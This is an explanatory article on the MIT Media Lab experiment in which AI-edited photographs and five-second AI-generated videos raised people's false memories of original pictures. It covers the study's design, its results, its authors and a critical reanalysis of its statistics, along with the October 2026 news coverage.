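# The MIT Media Lab experiment on AI-edited photographs and false memories

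## What the study is and when it was done

In an experiment with 200 people and 24 photographs, researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that people who saw an AI-altered version of a photograph made more mistakes when later asked about the original. Short AI-made videos of altered pictures had the largest effect. People who watched them gave about twice as many wrong answers as people who saw the original photographs a second time, and were surer of those wrong answers.

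The experiment dates from 2024, though it became world news only in October 2026. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) first described it that September in *Synthetic Human Memories*, a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), so the 200 people must have taken part by then. The magazine *New Scientist* covered the results on 26 September 2024. MIT News, the university's news office, highlighted a comment in that article by Samantha Chan, one of the researchers, who worried most about users who do not know that a picture has changed.

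The Association for Computing Machinery published the final version on 25 April 2025 in the proceedings of CHI, its conference on human factors in computing, which met that year in Yokohama. The abstract of the published *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) gives the same design as the preprint, with four groups of 50 people, and the same two main results. The group that watched videos of edited pictures had 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group, which saw only unedited pictures, and 1.19 times as much confidence in them. The preprint and the conference paper are therefore two versions of one report on the same experiment.

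### The October 2026 coverage

On 15 October 2026 *The Washington Post* ran an article on AI and false memories, for which it interviewed Pattie Maes, the Media Lab professor whose team ran the experiment. Other outlets retold it within days but left out the date of the research. *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, 2026), on the technology site Gizmodo, gave no date for Maes's experiment, though it placed a different study, on political deepfakes, in "last year". *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular lo que recordamos* (Montoro, 2026), on the Argentine news site Infobae, gave no date either. *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence* (Leong, 2026), on the hardware site HotHardware, called it "a recent MIT study" and credited the *Post*.

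The Chinese technology site DoNews made the most obvious error. Its article *研究证实AI篡改图像可植入虚假记忆* ("Research confirms that AI-altered images can implant false memories", 2026) dates the experiment by Maes's team to October 2026. A disclaimer under the article states that an AI model generated the text automatically.

The details in these reports leave little doubt about which experiment they describe.

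| Detail | In the reports of October 2026 | In the preprint of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 (Montoro, DoNews) | 200 |
| Photographs | 24 everyday pictures (Montoro, DoNews) | 24 |
| Wedding | A wedding among the scenes; changed facial expressions (Montoro) | A bride; a question about whether she was smiling |
| Race | A race among the scenes (Montoro) | A runner whose ethnicity the researchers changed |
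| Soldiers | Military personnel added (Montoro, DoNews) | More military presence in one picture, uniforms removed from another |
| Climate | Signs of climate change added (Montoro, DoNews) | Melting ice removed |

The news reports differ from the study only in their description of the climate picture. Pataranutaporn and colleagues removed the visible effects of warming from it, but both news reports say they were added. The two outlets probably drew on a common account, or one drew on the other, since a second experiment that repeated everything else is an unlikely explanation. The error rates also help identify the study. A 2026 article that gives the figures 18.9% and 38.7% is reporting results from the 2024 preprint, the first for the control group and the second for the group that watched videos of edited pictures.

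In late November 2026, the MIT Media Lab's project page listed three studies of AI and false memory: the photograph experiment, a 2024 preprint on chatbots in simulated witness interviews, and a March 2025 paper on chatbots that slip false details into a conversation. Nothing on the list is later than April 2025. The group may have run a newer experiment that it has not yet published or added to the page, but the October coverage gives no sign of one.

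The 2026 reports describe the same experiment on the same 200 people as the 2024 paper, though someone who remembers the paper could take them for a second experiment that confirmed it. The researchers altered the pictures with the AI features of Adobe Photoshop and animated them with Dream Machine, a video generator from the company Luma. They used both tools as they worked in 2024, so the experiment cannot show how the tools of late 2026 would affect the same people's answers.

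### The authors

The paper has five authors, and the first is Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the Media Lab. Flam's Bloomberg column of August 2025, *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it*, credits him with leading all three of the group's memory experiments, although the Media Lab's own citations list Chan first on the study of witness interviews. Pataranutaporn told Flam that "people don't usually question their own memory" and that tampering with it is a very different process from fooling people with a deepfake, a realistic fabrication of a person made with AI. To pass off a false story, a forger has to build a convincing copy of a newspaper's website, while someone who tampers with memory only has to persuade people that they once read the story there.

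Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok, the second author, listed his affiliation as the University of the Thai Chamber of Commerce in Bangkok. Samantha Chan was a postdoctoral fellow at MIT when the preprint appeared. In 2019 she had published a test of digital training meant to improve older adults' prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right time.

Elizabeth Loftus, of the University of California, Irvine, is the psychologist on the team and by far its best-known member. Flam writes that she has spent 50 years showing how easily people remember things that never happened, particularly when police and prosecutors question them. The photograph experiment follows the pattern of that research. People see something, later encounter a false version of it, and then answer questions about the original.

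Pattie Maes is the last author. According to Montoro, the result surprised her, and she told the *Post* that she considered all of this very dangerous. In the paper, Pataranutaporn and colleagues also propose beneficial uses, such as therapists using edited pictures to make a patient's bad memory less distressing, but they tested none of them.

Maes has a professional interest in whether AI distorts memory because her group builds AI systems meant to support it. Memoro is a wearable assistant that follows a conversation and supplies facts the wearer has forgotten. MemPal helps older people find things they have misplaced at home. Pataranutaporn and colleagues trace this kind of work back to Doug Engelbart, who in 1962 imagined the computer as an extension of human intellect and memory. But once people keep part of their memory in files, any person or system that edits the files can change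 what they remember. *Remember You* (2026), a paper on chatbots that imitate the dead, describes Memoro as an AI system designed to help people recall their past, and adds that such systems can create false memories when they edit, delete or replace information.

### Terms

Psychologists describe memory as reconstruction. People keep only part of what they see, and when they recall an event they rebuild the rest from what they know about similar events. A wedding guest who never noticed the bride's face may still remember her smiling, since brides usually smile. This usually works well enough, but something the guest sees later, such as a retouched photograph, can also fill the gaps.

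A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen or happened differently. Axios' *Deepfakes and false memories* (2019) gives examples ranging from the trivial case of a person who saw a stop sign and remembers a yield sign to an eyewitness whose mistake sends an innocent person to prison. In everyday speech, the term suggests a whole scene that the person can picture vividly and would swear to.

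The MIT researchers used a much looser definition of a false memory. They asked participants whether some detail had been in the original picture, and participants could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. Any wrong answer counted as a false memory, but "unsure" did not, so a bad guess counted as much as a vivid recollection of a soldier who was never there. Because people forget and guess, the control group had false memories on 18.9% of the relevant questions without seeing any altered pictures. The evidence that the AI edits had an effect is how far the other groups' rates exceeded that level, though a count of wrong answers can't fully support a headline about "implanted" memories.

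The misinformation effect is the finding that wrong information encountered after an event changes what people later report about it. For example, a driver who passes a stop sign and is later asked what happened at the yield sign becomes more likely to report a yield sign. In the photograph experiment, the altered picture replaces the misleading question.

Generative editing means changing part of a picture with AI software that invents what fills the space. If a user removes a soldier, the software invents the wall behind him. The same tools can add a vehicle to an empty street or turn day into night, usually without a visible seam. Image-to-video generation turns a still picture into a short clip. All the movement is invented, even when nobody has edited the photograph, because a photograph doesn't record what happened next. The clips in this experiment lasted five seconds.

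Pataranutaporn and colleagues distinguish AI edits from deepfakes. A deepfake, in their usage, is typically a complete fabrication, often with a malicious purpose, whereas an AI edit makes a small change to a real picture. They argue that people may be on guard against an obvious fake but miss a small change to something they have really seen. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the experiment did not compare AI edits with deepfakes. The researchers also believed theirs to be the first study of manipulated videos and false memory, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments on political deepfakes that they cite. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that theirs was the first study of false memory to use videos made from lightly edited photographs.

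The control group went through the same experiment as everyone else but saw the original photographs twice, with no AI edits, so its mistakes show how much people get wrong from ordinary forgetting. The MIT team also pre-registered the study with AsPredicted, under the number 188511. In pre-registration, researchers deposit a plan with an independent service, ideally before they collect any data, stating what they will measure and how they will analyze it. That makes it harder to try many analyses afterwards and publish the one that came out best. When the preprint appeared, the entry was still closed to the public to keep the authors anonymous to reviewers, so the preprint's first readers could not compare the analysis with the plan.

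## How the experiment was run

The experiment took place entirely online, in a Qualtrics survey. Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 200 United States residents, half women and half men, through CloudResearch, a service that finds participants for online studies. Their ages ranged from 20 to 73, with a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of about 12 years.

### One session from start to finish

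Participants first signed a consent form, which disclosed that the study might involve deception. As a cover story, the researchers then told them in the survey's introduction that they would look at a set of pictures, then at "filtered" versions of the same pictures, and finally answer some questions to give "feedback" on the filter.

The researchers used a cover story to hide the memory test because they wanted participants to look at the pictures as they would on a phone, not study them. But the cover story also let everyone know that the second set had been through a filter, whereas much of the worry about AI edits concerns people who don't know a picture has changed. The warning may have put some participants on their guard. Others may have expected the brighter colors and smoother skin that most filters produce, not an extra army vehicle. We can't tell from the data which reaction was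 more common, because none of the questions listed in the preprint asked whether people had noticed the changes.

After an attention check, meant to catch people who click through without reading, participants had two minutes to view the 24 original pictures, an average of five seconds each. They could swipe back and forth through the set, as on Instagram, but could not return to it once they had finished.

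Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes. This was a filler task, which keeps people too busy to rehearse what they have just seen and separates the first set of pictures from the second.

The participant then viewed the second set, which carried a notice calling the pictures AI-enhanced. The control group saw this notice too, although its pictures were the originals. The preprint gives no viewing time for this stage. This small omission matters because two of the groups watched videos, and people may spend longer on a moving picture or watch it more closely. Any such difference in attention would be included in the measured effect of video.

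A second attention check came before the memory test, which had 24 questions, one for each original picture. At the end, participants gave their age, gender and education, reported any technical problems, and said how familiar they were with AI filters. They also rated their own memory, for example by saying how far they agreed that they could see pictures of 16 everyday objects once and then name two of them. Another group of items measured distrust of official information, with statements such as "The rich manipulate press". The researchers wanted to know whether some kinds of people are easier to mislead than others.

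The timings come from the preprint. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Pataranutaporn and colleagues mention no change to the method.

### The four groups

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups in a two-by-two design. Participants saw a set of photographs and then a second set, which was either unedited or edited by AI and consisted of either still pictures or videos. In an October 2026 summary of the procedure, Yildirim described only two kinds of participant, those who saw the same photographs again and those who saw versions altered by AI.

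| | Still pictures | Five-second videos |
|---|---|---|
| **Unedited** | Control group (49 people) | Videos of unedited pictures (50 people) |
| **Edited** | Edited pictures (51 people) | Videos of edited pictures (50 people) |

Both versions of the paper give the size of each group as 50, but the averages in the preprint fit the slightly different group sizes in the table. The control group, for example, averaged 2.265 wrong answers per person on the critical pictures, which is 111 wrong answers divided by 49 people. No whole number of answers divided by 50 gives that average. The group that saw edited pictures averaged 3.765, which is 192 divided by 51. A difference of one person does not affect the conclusions.

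One group watched videos of unedited pictures. Without this group, the researchers could not tell whether any extra mistakes among people who watched videos of edited pictures came from the edit, the movement or both. The two-by-two design lets them compare edited with unedited stills, and edited with unedited videos, so that only the edit differs in each comparison. They can also compare stills with videos of the same pictures to isolate the effect of animation.

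The isolation is imperfect because the software generates artificial movement even when it animates an unedited photograph. The group shown these videos therefore saw some false information about the original scenes, though nobody had chosen that information or checked it against the questions.

### The pictures and the edits

The researchers chose 24 copyright-free photographs of the kinds people see online. They included politicians shaking hands with other leaders, views from a trip, and a portrait of a NASA astronaut. None had any personal connection to the participants.

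For the groups that saw edits, the researchers altered 12 of the 24 pictures with the AI tools in Adobe Photoshop. Four of these critical pictures came from daily life, four from the news, and four from documentaries and archives. The researchers left the other 12 unaltered to check whether the groups had similar memories to begin with. If one group had happened to contain people with worse memories, it should have done worse on the unaltered pictures too, but the groups performed similarly on them.

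Pataranutaporn and colleagues sorted the edits by what they changed.

- **People:** They changed a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity, and the gender of one person in a group.
- **Objects:** They added a military vehicle to one picture and a stop sign to another, and removed military uniforms from a third.
- **Surroundings:** They removed melting ice from a landscape, changed the time of day in one picture and replaced the background of another.

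That makes nine edits, three of each kind, although the researchers altered 12 pictures. The percentages they report for each kind also fit three pictures apiece, so three of the altered pictures seem to fall outside this classification. This matters when comparing edits to people with edits to objects, because each kind has so few photographs that one unusually memorable picture could shift its average a good deal.

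The researchers also deliberately kept the edits fairly mild. They avoided alterations that could damage someone's reputation, left out extremist content, and used political figures from countries with little influence on US politics. As an example of what they would not show people, they cite a video that falsely shows a president committing a crime. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that the experiment tested changes a viewer could easily overlook. It provides little evidence about shocking changes, which people might remember better or might refuse to believe.

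The researchers made the videos with Luma's Dream Machine, mostly using its automatic setting, which generated movement to suit each picture without written instructions. They added short prompts for a few pictures that the software handled poorly. A full set of 24 five-second clips would take two minutes to watch, the same time that people had for the originals.

### The questions

For every question, participants saw the picture again with the important detail masked, so they could tell which photograph the question was about without being given the answer. This prevents them from attaching a correctly remembered detail to the wrong photograph, but not from confusing the two versions of the same photograph, which were identical outside the mask.

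The questions all began the same way, as in "Did you remember seeing a military vehicle in the picture?" and "Did you remember seeing the guy wearing a military uniform?" Participants could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. They then rated their confidence in the answer from 1 ("extremely lacking confidence") to 7 ("extremely confident"), with 4 as the neutral point.

Agreeing counted as a false memory for some pictures and disagreeing for others, depending on the edit.

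| Edit | What the question asked about | Correct answer | False memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicle added | A military vehicle | Disagree | Agree |
| Stop sign added | A sign on the street | Disagree | Agree |
| Military uniforms removed | A man in a military uniform | Agree | Disagree |
| Melting ice removed | Land entirely covered by snow, with no ocean water | Disagree | Agree |

The researchers balanced questions about added details against questions about removed ones because some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. If "agree" had always been the answer that indicated a false memory, those people would have seemed to have very poor memories. With a mixture, their habit produces errors on some questions and correct answers on others.

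The wording of the questions is a weaker part of the design than the balancing. "Did you remember seeing" is about the participant's memory, but the researchers score the answer against the original picture. Someone who saw a uniform in the original and forgot it may well answer "disagree" honestly, which counts as a false memory. They could choose "unsure", but the question gives them little reason to. The problem is much smaller for added details, because someone who agrees that they remember a military vehicle when the original had none has reported something that was not there.

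This ambiguity affected all four groups, so it cannot by itself explain why some made more errors than others. But it means "false memory" here covers both reporting something that was absent and failing to report something that was present. A person who saw the soldier without his uniform in the second set might confidently remember him in ordinary clothes, or might have forgotten the uniform. Either way, they would answer "disagree", though their confidence rating gives some hint of which happened.

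Participants also had to remember which set of images the questions were about. The instruction at the top of the questionnaire referred to the original images, but only the first two questions repeated the word "original". The other 22 didn't specify a version. Anyone who missed or forgot the instruction could have described the second version accurately and been marked wrong. The control group could not make this mistake, since both of its sets were the same. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from people who misunderstood the task, and their number can't be estimated from the experiment. A follow-up question asking whether a detail had appeared in the first set, the second or both would have helped identify them.

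### The wedding picture from start to finish

The first question in the memory test was about a photograph of a wedding: "Did you remember seeing the bride smiling in the original picture?" In their text, Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the edit only as a change to the woman's expression. Suppose that the bride smiles in the original and looks serious in the edited version.

All 200 participants see the smiling bride first, for perhaps five seconds, among 23 other pictures. They play Pac-Man. What they see next depends on their group:

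- The control group sees the same smiling bride again.
- The second group sees a still picture of her looking serious.
- The third watches a clip made from the original photograph. She starts with a smile, but the software invents what her face does over the next five seconds, and the smile might widen or fade.
- The fourth watches a clip of the serious bride, whose expression now belongs to a person who seems to move and breathe.

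The researchers then show the wedding picture again with the bride's expression masked. A woman from the fourth group recalls a solemn bride, answers "disagree" and rates her confidence at 6. The bride was smiling in the original, so the researchers count this as a false memory. They would have counted "agree" as a correct memory and put "unsure" in a separate category.

A participant who saw a smiling bride, then an edited version in which the bride looked serious, has a false memory if she later disagrees that the bride was smiling. If the edit had instead given a serious bride a smile, "agree" would be the false memory. The participant's answer is one of 12 on the critical pictures, so it adds about 8 percentage points to her false-memory rate. If she also reports the added military vehicle and the added stop sign, and gets the other nine right, her rate is three out of 12, or 25%. The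 researchers then average the rates of everyone in her group.

Even in this simple case, the wrong answer has several possible explanations. The woman may have confused the two versions, forgotten the first and relied on the second, or guessed without ever having looked at the bride's face.

### What the design leaves out

The paper opens with a drawing of two situations. In one, a person uses AI to make a photograph of their own experience look happier, looks at it again much later, and remembers the happier version. In the other, a phone's camera automatically deletes a bystander from a photograph, and the phone's owner later gives false testimony about a crime. In both, a photograph distorts someone's memory of an event they lived through.

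The participants had not experienced the events in the photographs. They saw a stranger's photograph on a screen for five seconds, and then another image that was almost the same. A guest at a real wedding could compare a doctored picture with hours of memories, such as the speeches, the weather and a conversation with the bride. Confusing two similar images is much easier than confusing a photograph with a day of one's life. The procedure is closer to what happens when someone sees a news photograph in the morning and an altered copy on social media in the afternoon, and the researchers say they chiefly had social media and news in mind.

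The participants did not make any of the edits themselves. Someone who removes a stranger from a holiday photograph knows, at least for a while, that the stranger was there. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people eventually forget their own edits, and that the picture would then mislead them as it would anyone else. They recommend a follow-up study on whether it matters who does the editing.

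Participants took the memory test within minutes of seeing the original photographs, with only the second set and a two-minute game in between. The researchers did not test them again later, so it is unknown how long the false memories lasted. A longer gap before the test could change the results in either direction, because people would forget more of both the original and the altered version. In the same laboratory's study of simulated witness interviews, participants took one memory test immediately and another a week later, according to the MIT Media Lab. The researchers in the photograph experiment also did not test whether the false memories would survive a correction.

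People also saw the altered pictures only once. The researchers expect that more exposure would have strengthened the effect, because false memories in Loftus's work often develop through gradual, repeated suggestion. That is plausible, though each extra viewing would also give people another chance to notice the changes.

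## How many false memories the altered pictures produced

People in all four groups gave wrong answers about the original photographs, and those who had seen edited versions gave the most. The table uses data from the preprint by Pataranutaporn and colleagues to show each group's averages for the 12 critical pictures. The last column is 12 minus the wrong and correct answers.

| Group | False-memory rate | Wrong answers (of 12) | Correct | Unsure |
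|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 18.9% | 2.27 | 7.94 | 1.80 |
| Videos of unedited pictures | 23.7% | 2.84 | 6.98 | 2.18 |
| Edited pictures | 31.4% | 3.77 | 6.47 | 1.76 |
| Videos of edited pictures | 38.7% | 4.64 | 5.26 | 2.10 |

The average person who watched videos of edited pictures got 38.7% of the 12 questions wrong, or between four and five questions. This figure is not the share of people who came away with a false memory. The control group averaged 2.27 errors, so edited pictures added about 1.5 errors per person (one for every eight questions), and videos of edited pictures added about 2.4 (one for every five).

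The headline ratio of 2.05 is 38.7% divided by the control group's 18.9%. The same calculation gives 1.66 for edited pictures (the preprint has 1.67) and 1.25 for videos of unedited pictures. A ratio depends heavily on how well the control group did. If the questions had been easier and the control group had averaged one error, the same 2.4 added errors would have produced a ratio of 3.4. "Two or three more mistakes out of 12" therefore gives a better idea of what happened than "twice as many false memories", though the second description is also accurate.

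### How large the effect is

Some people remember pictures much better than others, and an effect of 1.5 errors means more when these differences are small. The standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically fall from the average, was 1.7 wrong answers in the control group and 2.3 among people who watched videos of edited pictures.

Psychologists often express an effect as a standardized difference, also known as Cohen's d. They divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation of individuals, pooled over both groups. Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not report this measure, but their averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate it:

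- Edited pictures against control: (31.4 − 18.9) / 15.1 = 0.83
- Videos of edited pictures against control: (38.7 − 18.9) / 16.7 = 1.19

Psychologists conventionally call an effect size above 0.8 large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw edited pictures would have a higher error count than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 72% of the time. For videos of edited pictures, the figure would be about 80%, and with no effect it would be 50%. The real scores did not follow a bell curve, so these percentages are approximate.

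The standardized difference also depends on the number of questions, because a total over 12 questions averages out much of the luck in individual answers. On a single question, the chance of a wrong answer was 19% in the control group and 39% among people who watched videos of edited pictures, a standardized difference of only about 0.45. That smaller figure is the better measure of how an altered picture might affect a person's answer to one particular question.

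### What the wrong answers replaced

The added errors came almost entirely at the expense of correct answers. Compared with the control group, people who saw edited pictures gave 1.5 more wrong answers and 1.5 fewer correct ones, and they chose "unsure" just as often. People who watched videos of edited pictures gave 2.4 more wrong answers, 2.7 fewer correct ones and 0.3 more "unsure" ones. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they were unsure. (The preprint gives the probability for that test as 8.246, which is impossible, since a probability can't exceed 1. The accompanying test statistic corresponds to 0.82, so somebody probably misplaced the decimal point.)

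People who saw altered pictures gave more wrong answers rather than more "unsure" ones, which suggests that the second set did more than make the first harder to remember. Excluding "unsure" responses, 22% of the control group's answers were wrong, compared with 37% for people who saw edited pictures and 47% for people who watched videos of edited pictures. Someone guessing between "agree" and "disagree" without having seen the photographs would be wrong about half the time, so the video group did little better than guessing on these questions. Still, correct answers outnumbered wrong ones in every group, whereas nearly all the answers would have been wrong if everyone had answered from the edited version.

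These counts alone do not establish whether a wrong answer reflects a changed memory.

### Which differences were significant

Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all 200 people by their number of errors and measures how far apart the groups' average ranks are. If the second set of pictures had made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance about twice in ten million experiments. They then compared the groups two at a time. The table gives their P-values for these comparisons, each the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

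| Comparison | Added errors | Standardized difference | Reported P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pictures against control | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.00025 |
| Videos of edited pictures against control | 2.4 | 1.19 | below 0.0000001 |
| Videos of edited pictures against videos of unedited pictures | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.00006 |
| Videos of edited pictures against edited pictures | 0.9 | 0.42 | none |
| Videos of unedited pictures against control | 0.6 | 0.29 | none |

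Making six comparisons gives six chances of a fluke, so researchers usually adjust their P-values upward. The researchers name the Bonferroni correction in the preprint's methods section but a more lenient one, Benjamini-Hochberg, in the results. The choice makes no difference to the main findings. Even with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P-value by six, the P-value for edited pictures against control would be 0.0015. Editing a picture increased errors whether people saw stills or videos.

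The evidence that video increases false memories further is weaker. People who watched videos of edited pictures averaged 0.9 more errors than people who saw the same edits as stills, but the researchers do not report a significant difference between those two error counts. They do report significant differences in correct answers (5.26 against 6.47, P = 0.0078) and in a combined score that also takes confidence into account (P = 0.03). The abstract's claim that videos of edited pictures had "the strongest effect" is therefore true of the averages, but the researchers report no test that supports it for false memories.

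A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives an increase of 0.9 errors when edited pictures were turned into videos, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 1.7, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Animating unedited pictures added 0.6 errors. The two-by-two design also allows a better test of animation, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not report. Averaging the two effects uses all 200 people and gives about 0.7 errors, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.3. Averaging the effect of editing across stills and videos in the same way gives about 1.7 errors, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.2.

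On these figures, animation probably adds some errors, though less than half as many as editing. I see no sign that the two reinforce each other, because editing added 1.5 errors in stills and 1.8 in videos, and the difference of 0.3 is well within random variation. The data fit the simpler account that animation adds a few errors of its own, though the researchers write that video "amplifies" the effect of an edit.

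### The check on the 12 unaltered pictures

Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the same tests on the 12 unedited pictures and found no significant differences between the groups in wrong answers (P = 0.715), correct answers (P = 0.918) or "unsure" answers (P = 0.581). The groups therefore seem to have been well matched, and the extra errors appeared only on pictures the researchers had changed.

With about 50 people in each group, the check's statistical tests could easily miss a difference of half an error. The researchers also report only the test results, not the groups' averages, so readers can't see how hard the questions on the unaltered pictures were compared with the critical ones.

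The check also helps test the effect of animation, because the researchers turned all 24 pictures, including the unaltered ones, into clips for the groups that watched videos. If movement alone spoiled people's memory of a photograph, those groups should have made more mistakes on the unaltered pictures, but they did not noticeably do so. This is slightly at odds with the estimate that animation adds 0.7 errors on the critical pictures. The software may have happened to change more of the details that the critical questions asked about, or the 0.7 may be partly due to chance.

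### Two looks against one

The comparison with the control group has a more serious weakness, which the check on unaltered pictures cannot fix. The control group saw the true version of every critical picture twice, while people who saw edited pictures saw the true version once, for about five seconds, and then a false one. A second look at a picture helps people remember it, so the control group may have done better partly for that reason. The gap of 1.5 errors would then reflect both the effect of the false detail and the lack of a second look at the true version. Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not mention this among the study's limitations.

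Everyone saw the true version of the unaltered pictures twice. The groups' equal results on those pictures therefore show that they learned about equally well from two viewings, but this comparison can't show how well they would have done after only one.

One more group would separate the effect of the edits from the effect of losing a second look at the originals. Its members would see the 24 originals, play Pac-Man, see a second set in which 12 unrelated photographs replaced the critical pictures, and then take the same memory test. Like the people who saw edits, they would have seen each critical picture only once, but they would have received no false information about it. If this group averaged 3.0 errors, then of the 1.5 errors that edited pictures seemed to add, about 0.7 would come from the lost second look (3.0 − 2.27) and about 0.8 from the edit (3.77 − 3.0). If it averaged 2.3,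 practically the whole gap would come from the edit.

An even better comparison would show the critical pictures a second time with the important detail masked. People would see the rest of the scene again without learning anything more, true or false, about that detail. The researchers had already made masked versions for the memory test.

*Slip Through the Chat* (2025), the same laboratory's experiment with chatbots that slip false details into a conversation, included a group of this kind. Some of the 180 participants read an article and then received no further information about it, while others got an honest or a misleading account from a summary or a chatbot. This design lets researchers measure the benefit of an honest repetition separately from the harm of a misleading one.

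This problem does not affect the comparison between people who saw edited stills and people who watched videos made from them, because both groups had seen the true version once. The steady number of "unsure" answers also suggests that lost practice does not fully explain the results, since people who only remembered less should have been unsure more often.

### Results by content

In each category of picture (daily life, news and documentary), Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that errors rose from the control group to the group that watched videos of edited pictures, and that the groups differed significantly. The evidence was weakest for daily-life pictures, the kind people keep in their own albums. The test statistic there was about half as large as in the other two categories (P = 0.005, against 0.000004 for news and 0.00003 for documentary pictures). The edits may have been less effective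 in this category, or the four daily-life pictures may have been easier to remember, but four pictures are too few to tell.

### Results by type of edit

The researchers also compared edits to people, objects and surroundings, but they call this analysis exploratory and ran no significance tests on it. Three critical pictures fall outside these categories, and their results can be worked out by subtraction. For example, the control group gave 111 wrong answers in all and 65 on the nine classified pictures, which leaves 46 wrong answers out of 147 on the other three.

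| Type of edit | Control | Videos of unedited pictures | Edited pictures | Videos of edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Surroundings | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% |
| Three unclassified pictures (calculated) | 31.3% | 36.0% | 37.9% | 39.3% |

Results varied a lot between pictures. On the three unclassified pictures, even the control group got nearly a third of the questions wrong, and edits added only a few percentage points, perhaps because the questions were confusing or the edits were too faint to mislead many people. On the nine classified pictures, the false memory rate rose from 14.7% in the control group to 38.4% for videos of edited pictures, a ratio of 2.6, compared with 2.05 for all twelve.

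Edits to people produced the highest error rates. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that edits to surroundings had the largest relative effect, with people who watched videos of edited pictures forming 2.2 times as many false memories as the control group. But their averages for these two groups, 33.3% and 9.5%, give a ratio of 3.5. The researchers may have used the wrong ratio, since 2.2 matches the increase for edits to people in still pictures, from 19.0% to 41.8%. The 2.2 figure does not appear in the published paper's abstract.

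Errors about surroundings rose the most relative to the control group, largely because that group made so few of them, only 14 in 147 answers. Six more control errors would have cut the ratio from 3.5 to under 2.5. The increases for the three types are much more similar in percentage points. Videos of edited pictures added 26 points for people, 24 for surroundings and 21 for objects. The preprint also describes details about people as less open to distortion by AI, which is hard to reconcile with an error rate for those details that more than doubled with edited stills.

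More than half of the 0.9 extra errors for videos over stills came from the three pictures with edited objects, one of which was the picture with the added military vehicle. Edits to objects raised the error rate over the control group by only about 5 percentage points when people saw them as stills, but by 21 when they saw them as videos. A moving vehicle may be more noticeable than a parked one. But a single striking clip could also have produced much of the difference, which is another reason for caution about the effect of video.

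People who saw edited stills didn't get a second look at any of the 12 critical pictures, but their error rate on the object and unclassified pictures was only about 6 points above the control group's. If missing the second look raises the error rate about equally on every picture, it can't explain much more than 6 of the 12.5 points that separate the two groups overall. This ceiling is rough because it rests on six pictures, and a second look may help more with a face than with a street sign.

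### Age and other traits

Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a regression to test whether some kinds of people were easier to mislead. It estimated how the number of false memories changed with each trait while holding the others fixed. Only age had a significant effect (P = 0.010). Each additional year of age was associated with 0.031 fewer false memories, or about one fewer over 30 years (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 1.7 fewer).

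The regression does not support the researchers' conclusion that younger people are more susceptible to AI-altered media, possibly because they are used to it and trust it more. Its listed terms include age but not the interaction between age and group, which would show whether edits misled younger people more than older ones. Younger participants may have made more mistakes in every group, including the control group, for instance because they hurried through an online survey. The age result could also be a fluke, since the regression had eight coefficients and the chance that at least one would reach P = 0.01 by luck is about 8%.

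By contrast, *A meta-analysis of false memory in healthy and pathological cognitive aging* (Huan, Otgaar and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 150 articles and found that older adults are more prone to false memories than younger ones. For false memories that come from outside suggestion, the kind the photograph experiment tried to produce, the standardized difference was 0.46, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.67. Huan and colleagues attribute it partly to a decline in the ability to remember exact details and where a memory came from. The two findings do not quite contradict each other, because the meta-analysis compared young adults with old ones, and the MIT sample, with an average age of 38, contained few old people. But with so much evidence against it, the MIT result is a poor basis for thinking that age protects people from false memories.

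Gender, education, familiarity with AI filters, self-rated memory and distrust of official information had no significant effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues infer that altered media could mislead anyone, whatever their background or expertise. That may be true, but the estimates are too imprecise to show it. For example, the interval for familiarity with AI filters allows for the most familiar people making anywhere from 0.8 fewer errors than the least familiar to 1.3 more.

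## How sure people were of their false memories

People who watched videos of edited pictures made the most mistakes about the originals, and they were also the surest of those mistakes. On the scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, they rated their confidence in their wrong answers at 5.41 on average, compared with 4.54 in the control group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues give these figures for the critical pictures:

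| Group | Mean confidence in wrong answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.54 | 2.04 |
| Videos of unedited pictures | 4.38 | 2.22 |
| Edited pictures | 5.03 | 1.09 |
| Videos of edited pictures | 5.41 | 1.45 |

The abstract's figure of 1.19 times as much confidence is 5.41 divided by 4.54. A ratio is an awkward way to compare ratings because it depends on the arbitrary numbering of the scale. Numbering the same seven steps from 0 to 6 would have given a ratio of 1.25. The difference is 0.88 of a step, or about 0.5 when standardized, which is less than half the effect of the same videos on the number of errors. An average of 5.41 is slightly less than halfway from neutral to "extremely confident", though the researchers discuss the result under a heading about "alarming confidence".

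### Only one group was clearly surer

Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared the groups with the same rank-based tests they had used for the error counts. They found that people who watched videos of edited pictures were significantly surer of their wrong answers than the control group (P = 0.014), the people who watched videos of unedited pictures (P = 0.015) and the people who saw edited stills (P = 0.024). They reported no other significant differences. People who saw edited stills were on average half a step more confident than the control group, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.2 to 1.1.

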